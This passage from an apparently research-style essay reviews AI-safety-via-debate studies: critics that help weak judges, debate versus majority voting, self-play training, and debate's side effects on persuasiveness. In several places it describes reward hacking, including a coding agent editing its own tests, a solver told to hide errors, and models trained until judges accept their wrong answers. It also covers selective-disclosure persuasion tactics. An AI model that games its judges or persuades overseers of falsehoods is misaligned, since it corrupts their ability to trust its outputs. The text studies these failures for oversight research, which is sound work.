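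Other experiments suggest that the critic does need training. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that debate with a frozen critic did no better than the judge alone, and sometimes worse. They concluded that training the two together was essential. *RLAC* (Wu et al., 2026) also found that critics that learn during training work better than fixed ones on free-form text and code. Over a long training run, a solver can learn what a fixed critic misses, whereas best-of-n selection can only choose among texts the model would have written anyway. This could explain why a fixed critic was enough for Arcadia Alignment, though nobody has yet compared the two methods on the same tasks.

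### When a critic improves the judge's verdicts

A critic can improve the reward only if its response helps the judge make better decisions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured this effect directly, without training any model on the results. A strong model answered coding and logic questions, a second copy of it agreed or disagreed with the answer and gave reasons, and a weaker model from the same family judged the answer. The paper compared this setup with consultancy, in which the strong model defended its answer with no opponent.

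Debate helped in three of the five pairs of models tested. In those pairs, the judge approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Reducing wrong approvals is more useful for training than reducing wrong rejections, because approving a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat the mistake, while rejecting a correct one only wastes an example. Adding a second consultant who argued for the same answer did not produce the same improvement.

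Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that separated the successes from the failures. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's objections for itself. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B did not meet the second condition. As a judge, it had verified the answer in 67–82% of its correct verdicts in consultancy, but in only 16–31% with a critic present, because it mostly summarised what the two sides had written. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

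Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, later added three mathematics pairs and reported a benefit in five of the eight pairs. The scores below are macro-F1 out of 100, which averages how well the judge recognises correct answers and how well it recognises wrong ones.

| Task | Debater and judge | Judge sees only the answer | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
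| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 77.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 73.9 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 69.0 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 74.6 |
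| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 57.5 |

The count of five comes from comparing debate with consultancy. For training, the column in which the judge sees only the answer is a more relevant comparison, because reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) usually works this way. Debate clearly beats the answer-only results in four pairs. In mathematics with gpt-oss, debate appears to have an advantage because consultancy misled the judge, but a judge that saw only the answer did just as well as one that saw a debate.

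A commenter objected that macro-F1 could favour debate merely because debate makes a judge less inclined to say yes. Elasky and colleagues recalculated the results as accuracy and still found gains of 2.5 to 10.9 points in the five successful pairs. The commenter also thought the setup was a "scaffolded grader", because the critic was free to agree with the answer and had no incentive to win. Elasky and colleagues agreed that it was not adversarial and said they planned to test both adversarial and non-adversarial debate under training.

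That difference matters because their judges often accepted the critic's claims with little scrutiny. The Qwen3.5-35B judge was correct in 87.5% of cases when the critic was right and only 46.6% when the critic was wrong, though the second group probably contained harder questions. A judge that defers this much does well with an honest critic, but a critic trained to win would soon learn to exploit that deference.

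### Is the accuracy gain a side effect?

Kenton and colleagues want accurate rewards for fuzzy tasks. They observe that many of the most impressive abilities of current AI systems come from training on crisp tasks such as mathematics and coding, but even these have fuzzy parts. For example, a program can pass its tests and still be hard to maintain. Humans are too slow to judge much of this work, since one attempt by an AI agent can run to millions of tokens. The researchers therefore expect developers to use each generation of models to judge the next, and they want debate to make those judgements reliable.

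Kenton and colleagues' primary motivation for debate is safety. They want to prevent emergent misalignment, in which narrow mistakes in training lead to broad bad behaviour, and they put this ahead of any training aimed specifically at honesty. Suppose a coding agent discovers that it can edit the tests its program is supposed to pass, and the judge doesn't notice. The reward then encourages cheating. If this happens often enough, the model may learn more generally that the ends justify the means, and apply this where no test is involved. Kenton and colleagues have not yet tested whether debate prevents this. They measured reward hacking on mathematics problems, and list effects on deception and similar behaviour as future work.

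They also say that they want the best possible aligned model for a given task, so better performance is part of the purpose and would be hard to remove. When the judge approves the wrong answer to the in-box problem, the model learns that fake reviews are rewarded and misses a chance to learn to count correctly. A critic who exposes the error corrects both problems. Kenton and colleagues suspect that debate reached a higher peak because a judge that stays reliable lets the model keep learning mathematics for longer before it turns to persuasion, but they do not know the exact mechanism.

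One side experiment shows how strongly the reward favours capability. The solver was told to give wrong answers and hide the mistakes. Early in training it followed these instructions, sometimes so clumsily that it mentioned them to the judge. By the end it was ignoring them and solving the problems, with about the same peak accuracy as a solver that had never received them. Solving the problem was apparently an easier way to win votes than concealing an error. The same thing happened when the judge worked alone, without debate. However, a prompt is much easier to override than a bad habit learned in training.

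For mathematics, the direct capability externality is close to zero, because anyone with an answer key would use it instead of debate and get a more accurate model at lower cost. Any large spillover would have to come from tasks that have no answer key.

### Fuzzy tasks

Reinforcement learning currently handles such tasks poorly because it depends on a judge that can recognise good solutions. According to *Conversation for Non-verifiable Learning* (Sui and Hooi, 2026), a model that learns creative writing, dialogue or ethical reasoning from another model's verdicts is limited by the quality of those verdicts.

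Suppose a model proposes two plans for testing whether a new teaching method works. One assigns pupils to the method at random, and the other lets schools volunteer. Both plans are fluent and detailed, and a weak judge gives each of them seven votes out of eight. The rewards are equal, so the model learns nothing about which plan is better. A critic then points out that schools that volunteer may already have keener teachers. The judge could not have thought of this alone but understands it when told, and the second plan drops to two votes. The critic finds less to say against the first plan, which keeps six. The rewards now differ by 0.5, and over thousands of such comparisons a model could learn to design better experiments.

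If this worked broadly, debate would supply the training signal now missing for planning research, writing long reports and other work that is hard to grade. The gain could be much larger than two points, because these tasks have no answer key to train on that already gives better results. Safety researchers want the same result, since people will need to trust AI systems with this kind of work.

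None of these experiments shows that debate training works on fuzzy tasks, where answers are hard to check. Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues, Arcadia Alignment, and Elasky and colleagues all used mathematics, code or logic so that they could check the results. Arcadia Alignment argues that it is right to start with checkable tasks, because a method that fails on them will almost certainly fail on fuzzy ones. Success on checkable tasks is much weaker evidence that a method will work on fuzzy ones.

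An objection to a proof usually concerns a step that is either valid or not. But every research plan has real weaknesses, and a critic can always name a few. The judge then has to decide how much each one matters, which is the kind of judgement it was already bad at. Kenton and colleagues also point out that merely plausible arguments are harder to tell from sound ones when there is no objective answer to check them against.

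They also found that when they trained on only a fifth of the problems, the model that learned from the answer key did noticeably worse on new problems, but the model that learned from the judge lost much less of its ability to earn reward. They infer that tricks for fooling a judge carry over to new questions more easily than mathematical skill does. For example, a confident tone works on any topic, whereas a method for counting letters in a pile helps only with similar puzzles. If the judge is easy to fool on a few tasks in a large mixture of fuzzy tasks, training on those few might therefore worsen the model's behaviour on the rest.

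Testing debate on mathematics may also have understated what it can do. The judge had to rule on the final answer, not the reasoning. Even if the critic exposed a bad step, the answer could still be right by luck, so the judge might have to solve the whole problem to find out. On a task where the reasoning itself counts, finding one serious flaw could be enough. The critic also had knowledge that it did not convey to the judge. When Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train the model to label solutions as right or wrong, it learned reasonably well, but when they rewarded it for bringing the frozen judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly. A better judge might be able to use more of the critic's knowledge.

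Testing any of this on fuzzy tasks requires some other measure of success. Kenton and colleagues suggest training small models with a small judge and using the verdicts of a more powerful judge, held out of training, as ground truth. This would catch tricks that work only on the small judge. But if both judges overrate the same confident prose, measured quality would keep rising while the work got worse, and researchers would need human experts to detect the decline.

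## Debate methods used to improve reasoning

In the work covered so far, debate is meant to give a weak judge better grounds for a verdict. A separate, larger literature studies multi-agent debate, in which several model instances exchange answers and criticism to reach a better answer, usually with no oversight aim. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) surveys 141 such studies. Other researchers train models against opponents or critics only to improve their reasoning. This work would be a large capability externality of safety research if the methods produced real gains and would not have existed without safety research.

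### Debating before giving an answer

The usual starting point is *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du et al., 2023). *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) describes the typical method. Several copies of a model, called agents, answer the same question independently. Each agent then reads the others' answers and writes a new one. After a few rounds, the agents vote. Unlike Irving and colleagues' debaters, these agents have no side to defend or judge to persuade, and they can change their answers.

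*CRAwDAD* (Vamosi, 2026) used a version of debate with two different models and no vote. In one question, talent and effort both help students get into elite institutions, and the two are correlated at −0.66 among admitted students. The models had to decide whether talent affects effort. DeepSeek-R1 answered yes because the correlation was strong. Qwen3 pointed out that the correlation comes from looking only at admitted students, since the less talented ones needed more effort to get in. DeepSeek-R1 then changed its answer to no, which was correct.

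On 10,112 questions about cause and effect, debate raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 78.0% to 87.5% and Qwen3's from 84.2% to 89.4%. Both models scored higher than Qwen3 had alone, so DeepSeek-R1 did more than adopt Qwen3's original answers. But a debate could run to four messages and the main comparison was with a single answer, so some of the gain may have come from the extra computation.

### Comparing debate with a vote

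Majority voting, which scaffolds use to correct mistakes, is a simpler way to spend extra computation. If a model picks the right one of two possible answers 60% of the time, the majority of five independent answers is right about 68% of the time, and the majority of nine about 73%.

Choi and colleagues measured how much of debate's benefit comes from this effect. They compared a vote on five agents' initial answers with the vote after two, three or five rounds of debate. The accuracies are averages over seven tests, and each model's debate result comes from the best of the nine debate versions they tried.

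| Model | One answer | Vote without debate | Best debate version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% |

Voting with five model calls did better than a two-round debate with fifteen. For Qwen, the difference came entirely from simple arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and debate scored 76%. On the other six tests, the two methods were practically tied at about 73%. For Llama, voting stayed about two points ahead even with the arithmetic test excluded.

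Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Imagine that an agent gives the right answer a weight of 6 and the wrong one a weight of 4, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. It reads five answers from agents like itself and adds 1 to the matching weight for each. On average three of the five are right, so the weights become 9 and 6, which is still 60%. If four happen to be right, the agent's belief in the right answer rises to 67%, and if only two are right, it falls to 53%. Writing p(t) for this belief after round t, the expected change is zero:

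E[p(t) | earlier rounds] = p(t−1)

In this model, discussion pushes some agents towards the truth and others away from it. The average stays the same, a property that makes the process a martingale, so only the vote improves accuracy.

The model assumes that a wrong answer is as persuasive as a right one, though a reader who compares a sound proof with a flawed one should be more likely to accept the sound one. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the model's result with a theory by Hu and colleagues in which debate can beat the vote under certain conditions. Choi and colleagues also used the answer key to prevent agents from abandoning correct answers, which raised accuracy on a formal logic test from 50% to 68% in five-round debates. This method requires knowing the answers in advance, but it shows how much accuracy ordinary debate loses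 when agents persuade each other to give up correct answers.

Newer tests compare debate and voting on the same budget. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared three agents debating for three rounds with nine independent answers, using a pool of 23 models. Debate beat a single answer but had no advantage over a vote among the nine. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (November 2026) reported that debate and two other ways of organising agents did no better than a vote with the same budget on six tests in which every agent had all the material. Confident agents sometimes outvoted the only agent that was right. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found a slight average advantage for debate, with many wins and losses cancelling out.

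Debate still seems to help in some settings. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, teams of different models overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. This fits Vamosi's result with two different models. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. In *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, agents outperformed the vote when the answer was spread over more documents than any one of them could read, but that gain comes from dividing up the reading.

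Tuning can also help. Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (*Should we be going MAD?*, 2023) found that debate did not reliably beat voting, but that adjusting how readily agents agreed could make it outperform every other method they tried. Chen, Niu and colleagues (*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, 2025) blame the agents' incentives. They argue that competing agents mislead each other, while agents that seek consensus drop useful objections too soon. A cooperative version found errors better than either. These results leave room for debate to improve, but most debate systems use three to five times as many tokens as a single agent, according to *iMAD* (2025), and a developer could use those tokens for a vote that needs no tuning.

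### Training models to learn from debates

The experiment with locked answers suggests that debate would work better if models could tell good arguments from bad ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, trained models to do this by adding a step to RLVR, a method they call Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning. The model first writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem and is rewarded for the correct ones. It is then shown two of them in random order, one with the most common answer and one with the second most common, and asked for a final answer. This answer is also rewarded if it matches the answer key.

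In the earlier example, suppose that the agent also checks the reasoning it reads and adds 5 to the weight of the right answer each round. After one round the weights are 14 and 6, and belief in the right answer has risen from 60% to 70%. The next two rounds raise it to 75% and then 78%. The steps shrink because each new piece of evidence counts for less against the weight already there. Meanwhile, agents that read the same text start to give the same answers, which makes their vote less informative. If any two agents' answers have correlation ρ, then N agents are worth only about

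N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Five agents with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.7. Liu, Chen and colleagues use these two effects to explain why debates tend to peak after a few rounds and then get worse.

These are their average scores on four mathematics tests for Qwen3-8B-Base.

| Training | One answer | Vote of five | Five agents after one debate round |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR alone | 52.7% | 54.2% | 53.6% |
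| RLVR with self-debate | 56.3% | 56.7% | 61.6% |

The 3.6-point gain for a single answer matters most for capability externalities, because it remains when the model is used without debate. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B gained 1.5 points. Some of the larger model's gain may come from extra practice, since it wrote up to twice as many solutions per problem as under ordinary training. The debate column also has an advantage over the vote because debate used ten model calls and the vote used five.

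In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), Samanta, Magesh and colleagues at Meta used debate to train a small model without an answer key. Three copies of the model answered a question, read each other's reasoning and answered again. The researchers treated the majority's final answer as correct and trained the model to prefer solutions that reached it over those that did not. Their best training method raised Llama-8B's accuracy on the MATH competition problems from 22.9% to 46.0% when it answered alone.

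Debate seems to have contributed to this, at least for some models. Llama-8B gained 17.1 points on MATH when trained with debate, but only 3.7 when trained in much the same way on a plain vote with no discussion. For the smallest model, though, another way of training on a plain vote did slightly better than debate.

The starting scores were low partly because Samanta and colleagues limited each response to 256 tokens. On one set of school mathematics problems, training reduced the share of the smallest model's debate responses with no readable answer from 13.8% to 0.6%, so the model learned to finish within the limit as well as to reason. The improvements persisted in tests without the limit. More fundamentally, the training reinforces any mistake the majority makes, as does training that rewards a model's own likely answers.

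### Training against an opponent

Training can also use competition without debate. In *SPIRAL* (2025), Liu, Yu and colleagues trained models by having them play noughts and crosses, a three-card form of poker and a simple trading game against themselves. The rules determine the winner, so the training needs no answer key or judge.

The team then tested the models on eight sets of mathematics, science and general reasoning questions. Qwen3-4B-Base's average score rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, although its training had included no such questions. One explanation is that the games teach habits that are useful elsewhere. For example, a poker player holding the lowest card loses two chips by calling a bet and one by folding, so it should fold. Late in training, this kind of case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the mathematics solutions.

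The gain depends heavily on the starting model. It was 10.1 points for Qwen3-8B-Base, but only 2.0 for a Llama model already trained to follow instructions and 1.4 for a DeepSeek model already trained on reasoning. The games may therefore largely bring out abilities that ordinary training would develop anyway. Qwen3-4B-Base gained 10.5 points, and imitating 25,000 games played by a stronger model was enough to produce 5.7 of them.

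In self-play, the model faced an opponent that improved at the same rate as it did. When it trained against a fixed Gemini model instead, its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning scores levelled off once it had found weaknesses to exploit. Self-play was difficult in a different way, because one set of weights had to learn from opposite rewards. In noughts and crosses, the first player has an advantage and often wins without playing especially well. Liu, Yu and colleagues therefore subtracted each role's average reward in that game from the reward it had just received. Without this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning. The same correction might help with debate training, where Kenton and colleagues had to slow learning to keep the solver and critic stable.

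RLAC, by Wu et al., is the training method closest to Irving and colleagues' debate. It uses a critic to improve free-form text and code. For example, one model writes a short biography, and the critic picks out one claim that is probably false. A separate program, the validator, checks that claim against Wikipedia. If the claim is false, the critic earns 1 and the writer 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed.

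A biography is fully correct only if its weakest claim is correct. If R(s, a, c) is 1 when answer a to request s meets requirement c, and 0 otherwise, the aim is to find the writer that achieves

max over writers, min over critics, of the average of R(s, a, c).

In RLAC, the writer must produce an answer that survives every objection the critic can raise. This is the same structure as the debate with one answer and one reply in Irving and colleagues' table of complexity classes. In that debate, however, a person with limited skill judges whether the objection is right, whereas RLAC's validator can look it up.

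RLAC raised the share of correct facts in eight-sentence biographies from 65.3% to 88.9%. Training that checked every fact reached 86.7% and used 438,949 checks, while RLAC used 76,800. In programming, where the critic proposes a test that the program might fail, RLAC raised the average score on several coding benchmarks from 55.1 to 56.6, compared with 55.9 for training on a fixed set of tests. RLAC used 2,000 training problems, while the fixed-test method used about 22,000.

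RLAC still needs ground truth. When Wu et al. replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, the writer became slightly less accurate than before training. The method therefore gets more use out of a trustworthy checker, but it can do little for a research plan whose weaknesses nobody can look up.

### A case that began with safety findings

In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) explain how safety research prompted their capability work, a link that is usually hard to establish. They cite Irving and colleagues and several later oversight studies, especially one in which Akbir Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters led judges to more accurate verdicts. They reasoned that if arguing to win helps a judge find the truth, it might also teach reasoning that carries over to new questions.

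Much of the experiment's design comes from the same research. Two copies of a model read a story and argue for opposite answers to a question about it, before a judge that cannot see the story. The experiment evolves the instructions given to the model while its weights stay fixed. It starts with 35 short instructions for how to argue, in styles such as logic, flattery and deception. In each of 20 generations, the instructions compete in a tournament, the worse half drop out, and a model writes new variants of the rest.

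Reedi and colleagues ran the process with two goals. Under the persuasion goal, an instruction scored well if the judge chose its side, whether or not that side was right. Under the truth goal, the two debaters scored as a team when the judge chose the correct answer. The main measure was the generalization gap, which is accuracy on the training questions minus accuracy on new ones. This table shows how many percentage points smaller the gap was under the persuasion goal.

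| Number of training questions | 7B model | 32B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.9 | 1.8 | 9.7 |
| 5 | 7.4 | 1.9 | −3.7 |
| 10 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 0.6 | −1.6 | 3.2 |

The headline effect of 13.94 points comes from the smallest model, using three training and three test questions. With a hundred of each, the effect ranges from a slight disadvantage to a 3.2-point advantage. The confidence intervals do little to show how reliable the 13.94-point result is, because they reflect variation among the 15 best instructions rather than variation in which questions were drawn.

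A smaller gap between accuracy on old and new questions does not mean better answers. An instruction that leads to 60% accuracy on both has no gap, but one that leads to 80% on old questions and 70% on new ones is more useful. Reedi and colleagues report that the persuasion goal often matched or beat the truth goal on new questions, but they measured how often the judge was right after a debate, not how well the model reasoned alone. The deceptive instructions also overtook the logical ones near the end of one run, a sign that persuasion carries risks.

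This case is good evidence that safety findings can inspire capability research, but weak evidence that the result made any AI system more capable. Khan's study was not the only inspiration. Reedi and colleagues also cite a theory from cognitive science that human reasoning is closely tied to persuading others, which could have suggested the same experiment. The project began at a hackathon, so others could have tried the idea without much effort.

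### Tracing the influence of safety research

The other training methods have much weaker links to the 2018 debate paper.

| Work | What decides the reward | Cites Irving and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, Chen and colleagues (self-debate) | An answer key | No |
| Samanta and colleagues | The majority after a debate | Yes, in a list of ways to combine answers |
| Liu, Yu and colleagues (SPIRAL) | The rules of a game | No |
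| Wu et al. (RLAC) | A fact-checker or program tests | No |
| Reedi and colleagues | A judge's verdict, or whether it is correct | Yes, as part of the case for the experiment |

Samanta and colleagues build on Du and colleagues' method. They cite both Du and colleagues and Irving and colleagues as using agreement between models to make answers more reliable, but Irving and colleagues' 2018 proposal relies on opposition between models. The citation is therefore weak evidence of where Samanta and colleagues' method came from.

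Safety research can influence capabilities papers that don't cite it, because some researchers work on both. Natasha Jaques, the corresponding author of SPIRAL, also co-wrote a 2025 paper on using self-play to make language models safer. SPIRAL cites that paper, but as an example of how hard it is to train several large models together. It also cites a 2024 OpenAI paper, co-written by the alignment researcher Jan Leike, that used adversarial training to make a model's solutions easier to follow. Expertise in making two models compete is evidently useful for both safety and capabilities, so some spillover is likely. However, SPIRAL also credits a long tradition of game-playing AI, including AlphaGo, that would have suggested the same approach.

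Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, also supported two of the three researchers behind *Debate or Vote*. Their main finding was that a simpler method works as well, so this funding probably did more to discourage elaborate debate systems than to advance them.

If safety research had a wider influence on multi-agent debate, it most likely came through Du and colleagues, whose method much later work builds on. But even if they owed the whole idea to Irving and colleagues, the externality when models answer questions would be small, because voting with the same amount of compute does about as well on most tests. The larger gains come from training, and the training methods that rely on answer keys, game rules or fact-checkers have other plausible origins.

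## Debate training and the power to persuade

Most of the training methods in the previous section reward a model for matching an answer key, winning under fixed rules or passing a fact-check, whereas debate rewards it for persuading a judge. A debater can do this by finding the truth and explaining it well, or by becoming more convincing regardless of what it is defending. A more convincing model is useful to anyone who wants to sell a product or swing an election, so greater persuasiveness would be a capability externality even if the model got no better at mathematics.

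### How an opponent could make lies costly

Irving and colleagues expected the opponent to address this problem by exposing false claims. Their argument holds even if debaters are skilled persuaders, as long as persuasion works better for the side that is right.

A debater can become more persuasive in general without the right side gaining any advantage. Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, make this easier to see. A debater rated E₁ beats one rated E₂ with probability

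1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

Suppose a model has a rating of 50 when it defends a right answer and −50 when it defends a wrong one. If it debates a copy of itself, the side with the right answer wins 64% of the time. If training then adds 300 points to both ratings, that win rate stays the same, because it depends only on the difference between the ratings.

The 300 points matter a great deal, though, if the same model argues alone. If we treat the judge's scepticism as a fixed opponent rated 0, the judge accepts 43% of the model's wrong answers before training and 81% afterwards.

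Training could instead widen the gap between the two ratings, as its designers hope. With a gap of 300 points, the correct side would win 85% of debates. A rise in the judge's accuracy is therefore evidence that the gap has grown, but it doesn't measure how much more persuasive the model has become overall.

### Judges who heard both sides

In 2024, when GPT-4-Turbo was among the strongest debaters available, two research groups tested whether better debaters lead judges towards the truth. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories. Two debaters with access to the story argued for different answers, and a judge who had not read it chose between them. Software checked the debaters' quotations against the text, so the judge could tell which were real.

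Without help, human judges chose correctly 60% of the time and model judges 48%. Consultancy, in which the consultant defended a wrong answer half the time, raised accuracy to 78% for humans and 54% for models. Debate raised it to 88% and 76%.

To make debaters more persuasive, Khan and colleagues had them write several versions of each argument and kept the one preferred by a model that, like the judge, had not seen the story. In a tournament of 20 debaters, debaters did better when defending the right answer, and this advantage was larger for those with higher overall ratings. Judges were also more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. For consultants, however, selection helped more when they were defending wrong answers, and the judge's accuracy fell.

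This kind of selection leaves a model's weights unchanged, so the debaters gained no skill they could use elsewhere. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, instead trained the debaters. Using pairs of speeches for the same side, they trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to favour the speech that left the judge more confident in that side. The trained model won 82.5% of its debates against the version from before this training, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. When they trained a consultant in much the same way, it persuaded the judge in about half its cases, up from 36%, but the judge became no more accurate.

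After training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story than it had at the start, while the consultant seemed to quote less. In the consultant's second speech, 98% of the quoted material had already appeared in its first. Debaters that won more often with the training judge also won more often with GPT-4o, which was not used in training (the correlation was 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants). The consultant may therefore have learned the quirks of one judge, while the debater learned more general skills.

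The debaters' replies to each other added little to the judge's accuracy. When Arnesen and colleagues showed the judge two consultants' speeches side by side, neither written in response to the other, accuracy was 75%, close to the 77% for debate. Verdicts were just as accurate in debates with only one round, where the debaters had no chance to reply. Seeing evidence for both answers helped the judge, but there was little sign that debaters were exposing each other's lies, which is how Irving and colleagues expected debate to work.

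In both studies, the encouraging result comes from judges who heard two sides. Arnesen and colleagues tested their trained debaters only in debates and used a separately trained model as a consultant, so the results don't show how persuasive the debaters would have been without an opponent. They concluded that larger models and more computing power might make it feasible to train much stronger persuaders.

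### Human and AI judges in 2026

How much persuasion helps the truth also depends on the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known facts about science and technology. They chose the human judges so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic. One of these judges might think that supersonic airliners never existed, and then have to decide whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for them. The AI judges in this table were not given false beliefs.

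| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma 3 4B were statistically significant. A lone consultant did not help people, whose accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

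The comparison is weaker evidence against AI judges than it appears, because most of them already knew the answers and so had more room to get worse than to improve. When the researchers used a prompt to give AI judges false beliefs, the results again varied by model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. But Gemma's sharp drop in accuracy is a concern for training, where the judge is usually a model. If debaters can persuade a judge to abandon correct answers this often, training will reward them for it.

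Rhetoric can also sway people, even with an opponent present. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) wrote debates about detective stories, then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, for example with needless jargon, logical fallacies or extra length. Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit. The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used them, whether that side named the true culprit or an innocent suspect.

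In this experiment, however, the opponent could not object to the tricks, because Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues left the other side's speeches unchanged. They also kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge. A trained opponent might point out a fallacy or use one of its own. If both sides used equally effective tricks, the effects on the verdict would tend to cancel out, as the 300 extra points did in the Elo example, but the model would still have learned the tricks.

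### Arguing without an opponent

None of these experiments trained a model in two-sided debates and then tested how well it persuades without an opponent, so the evidence about transfer is indirect. Some comes from models that argue in both settings, and some from models trained to persuade with no opponent.

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) compared debate with consultancy, in which a model argues without an opponent, on 145 moral and other subjective questions. They counted a model as believing an answer if it kept giving that answer when they repeated and reworded the question. In both settings, four models were more persuasive to a weaker model when they defended answers they believed. At least one source of persuasiveness therefore works with or without an opponent. This is fairly reassuring, because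 it suggests that these models were worse at arguing for claims they rejected.

The same experiment also gives two reasons for caution. When another model compared the arguments directly, it rated those that went against the debater's beliefs as better, especially in clarity and relevance. When debaters could choose a side, they tended to pick the one that suited the judge's described personality instead of the one they believed. The researchers prompted these models but did not train them. Debate training that assigns sides would give a model a lot of practice defending answers it rejects, which could gradually remove the advantage it has when arguing for what it believes.

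Reinforcement learning can teach one-sided persuasion. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained a Llama model with only three billion parameters to change the stated opinion of another model, the receiver. They rewarded it according to how far the receiver moved towards the desired position. The model became significantly more persuasive, and the improvement carried over to other kinds of receiver that it had not trained against.

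Their approach draws on Bayesian persuasion, a branch of game theory that studies how someone can influence a rational listener by choosing what information to reveal. Suppose 30% of a company's gadgets are reliable, and a shopper buys a gadget only if it is at least 50% likely to be reliable. If a test reveals exactly which gadgets are reliable, the company sells 30% of its gadgets. Suppose the company instead uses an easier test, which every reliable gadget passes along with three in seven of the unreliable ones. Then 60% of gadgets pass, and half of those are reliable, so the shopper buys every gadget that passes. The company has doubled its sales without lying, even if the shopper knows exactly how the test works.

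A rival who could publish the results of the stricter test would undo this gain. Debate is supposed to provide such a rival, so debate training may reward selective disclosure less than Cheng and You's training did. Their result shows that persuasion can generalise across listeners, but not that debate training teaches it.

Models can also become more persuasive with little change in their scores on ordinary capability tests. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) describes training three open models on 3,000 examples of successful and unsuccessful persuasion. The models became more persuasive with nearly every strategy tested, but their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, barely changed. The largest change was from 66.23% to 66.60%.

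Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, gives a more worrying example, though again with no opponent. A four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers and trained on those verdicts. Zhou had it answer without writing out its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. Over two rounds of training, the share of answers that passed the judge rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%.

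After training, the model's mistakes were also more convincing to other judges. A Llama judge accepted 57% of the wrong answers, up from 48%, and a Gemma judge accepted 92%, up from 76%. A panel of three judges from different model families, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, still accepted 55% of the wrong ones. The new wrong answers tended to be shorter than the old ones and neatly laid out, with errors in the arithmetic.

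Zhou also explains why the effect was so large. If accuracy is a, the judge's pass rate is

a × (share of right answers accepted) + (1 − a) × (share of wrong answers accepted).

The pass rate can exceed accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong. At 20% accuracy, the gap could have reached 80 points, and training produced one of about 74. When models could reason first and got 76–88% of problems right, the gap was only 9 to 13 points. Fuzzy tasks that a model often gets wrong could also allow a large gap. However, getting a judge to accept a wrong sum is very different from changing someone's mind about politics.

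### Persuading people

The largest experiment on AI persuasion of people suggests that training methods matter more than one might expect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. The model tried to move them towards an assigned position, without an opponent. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

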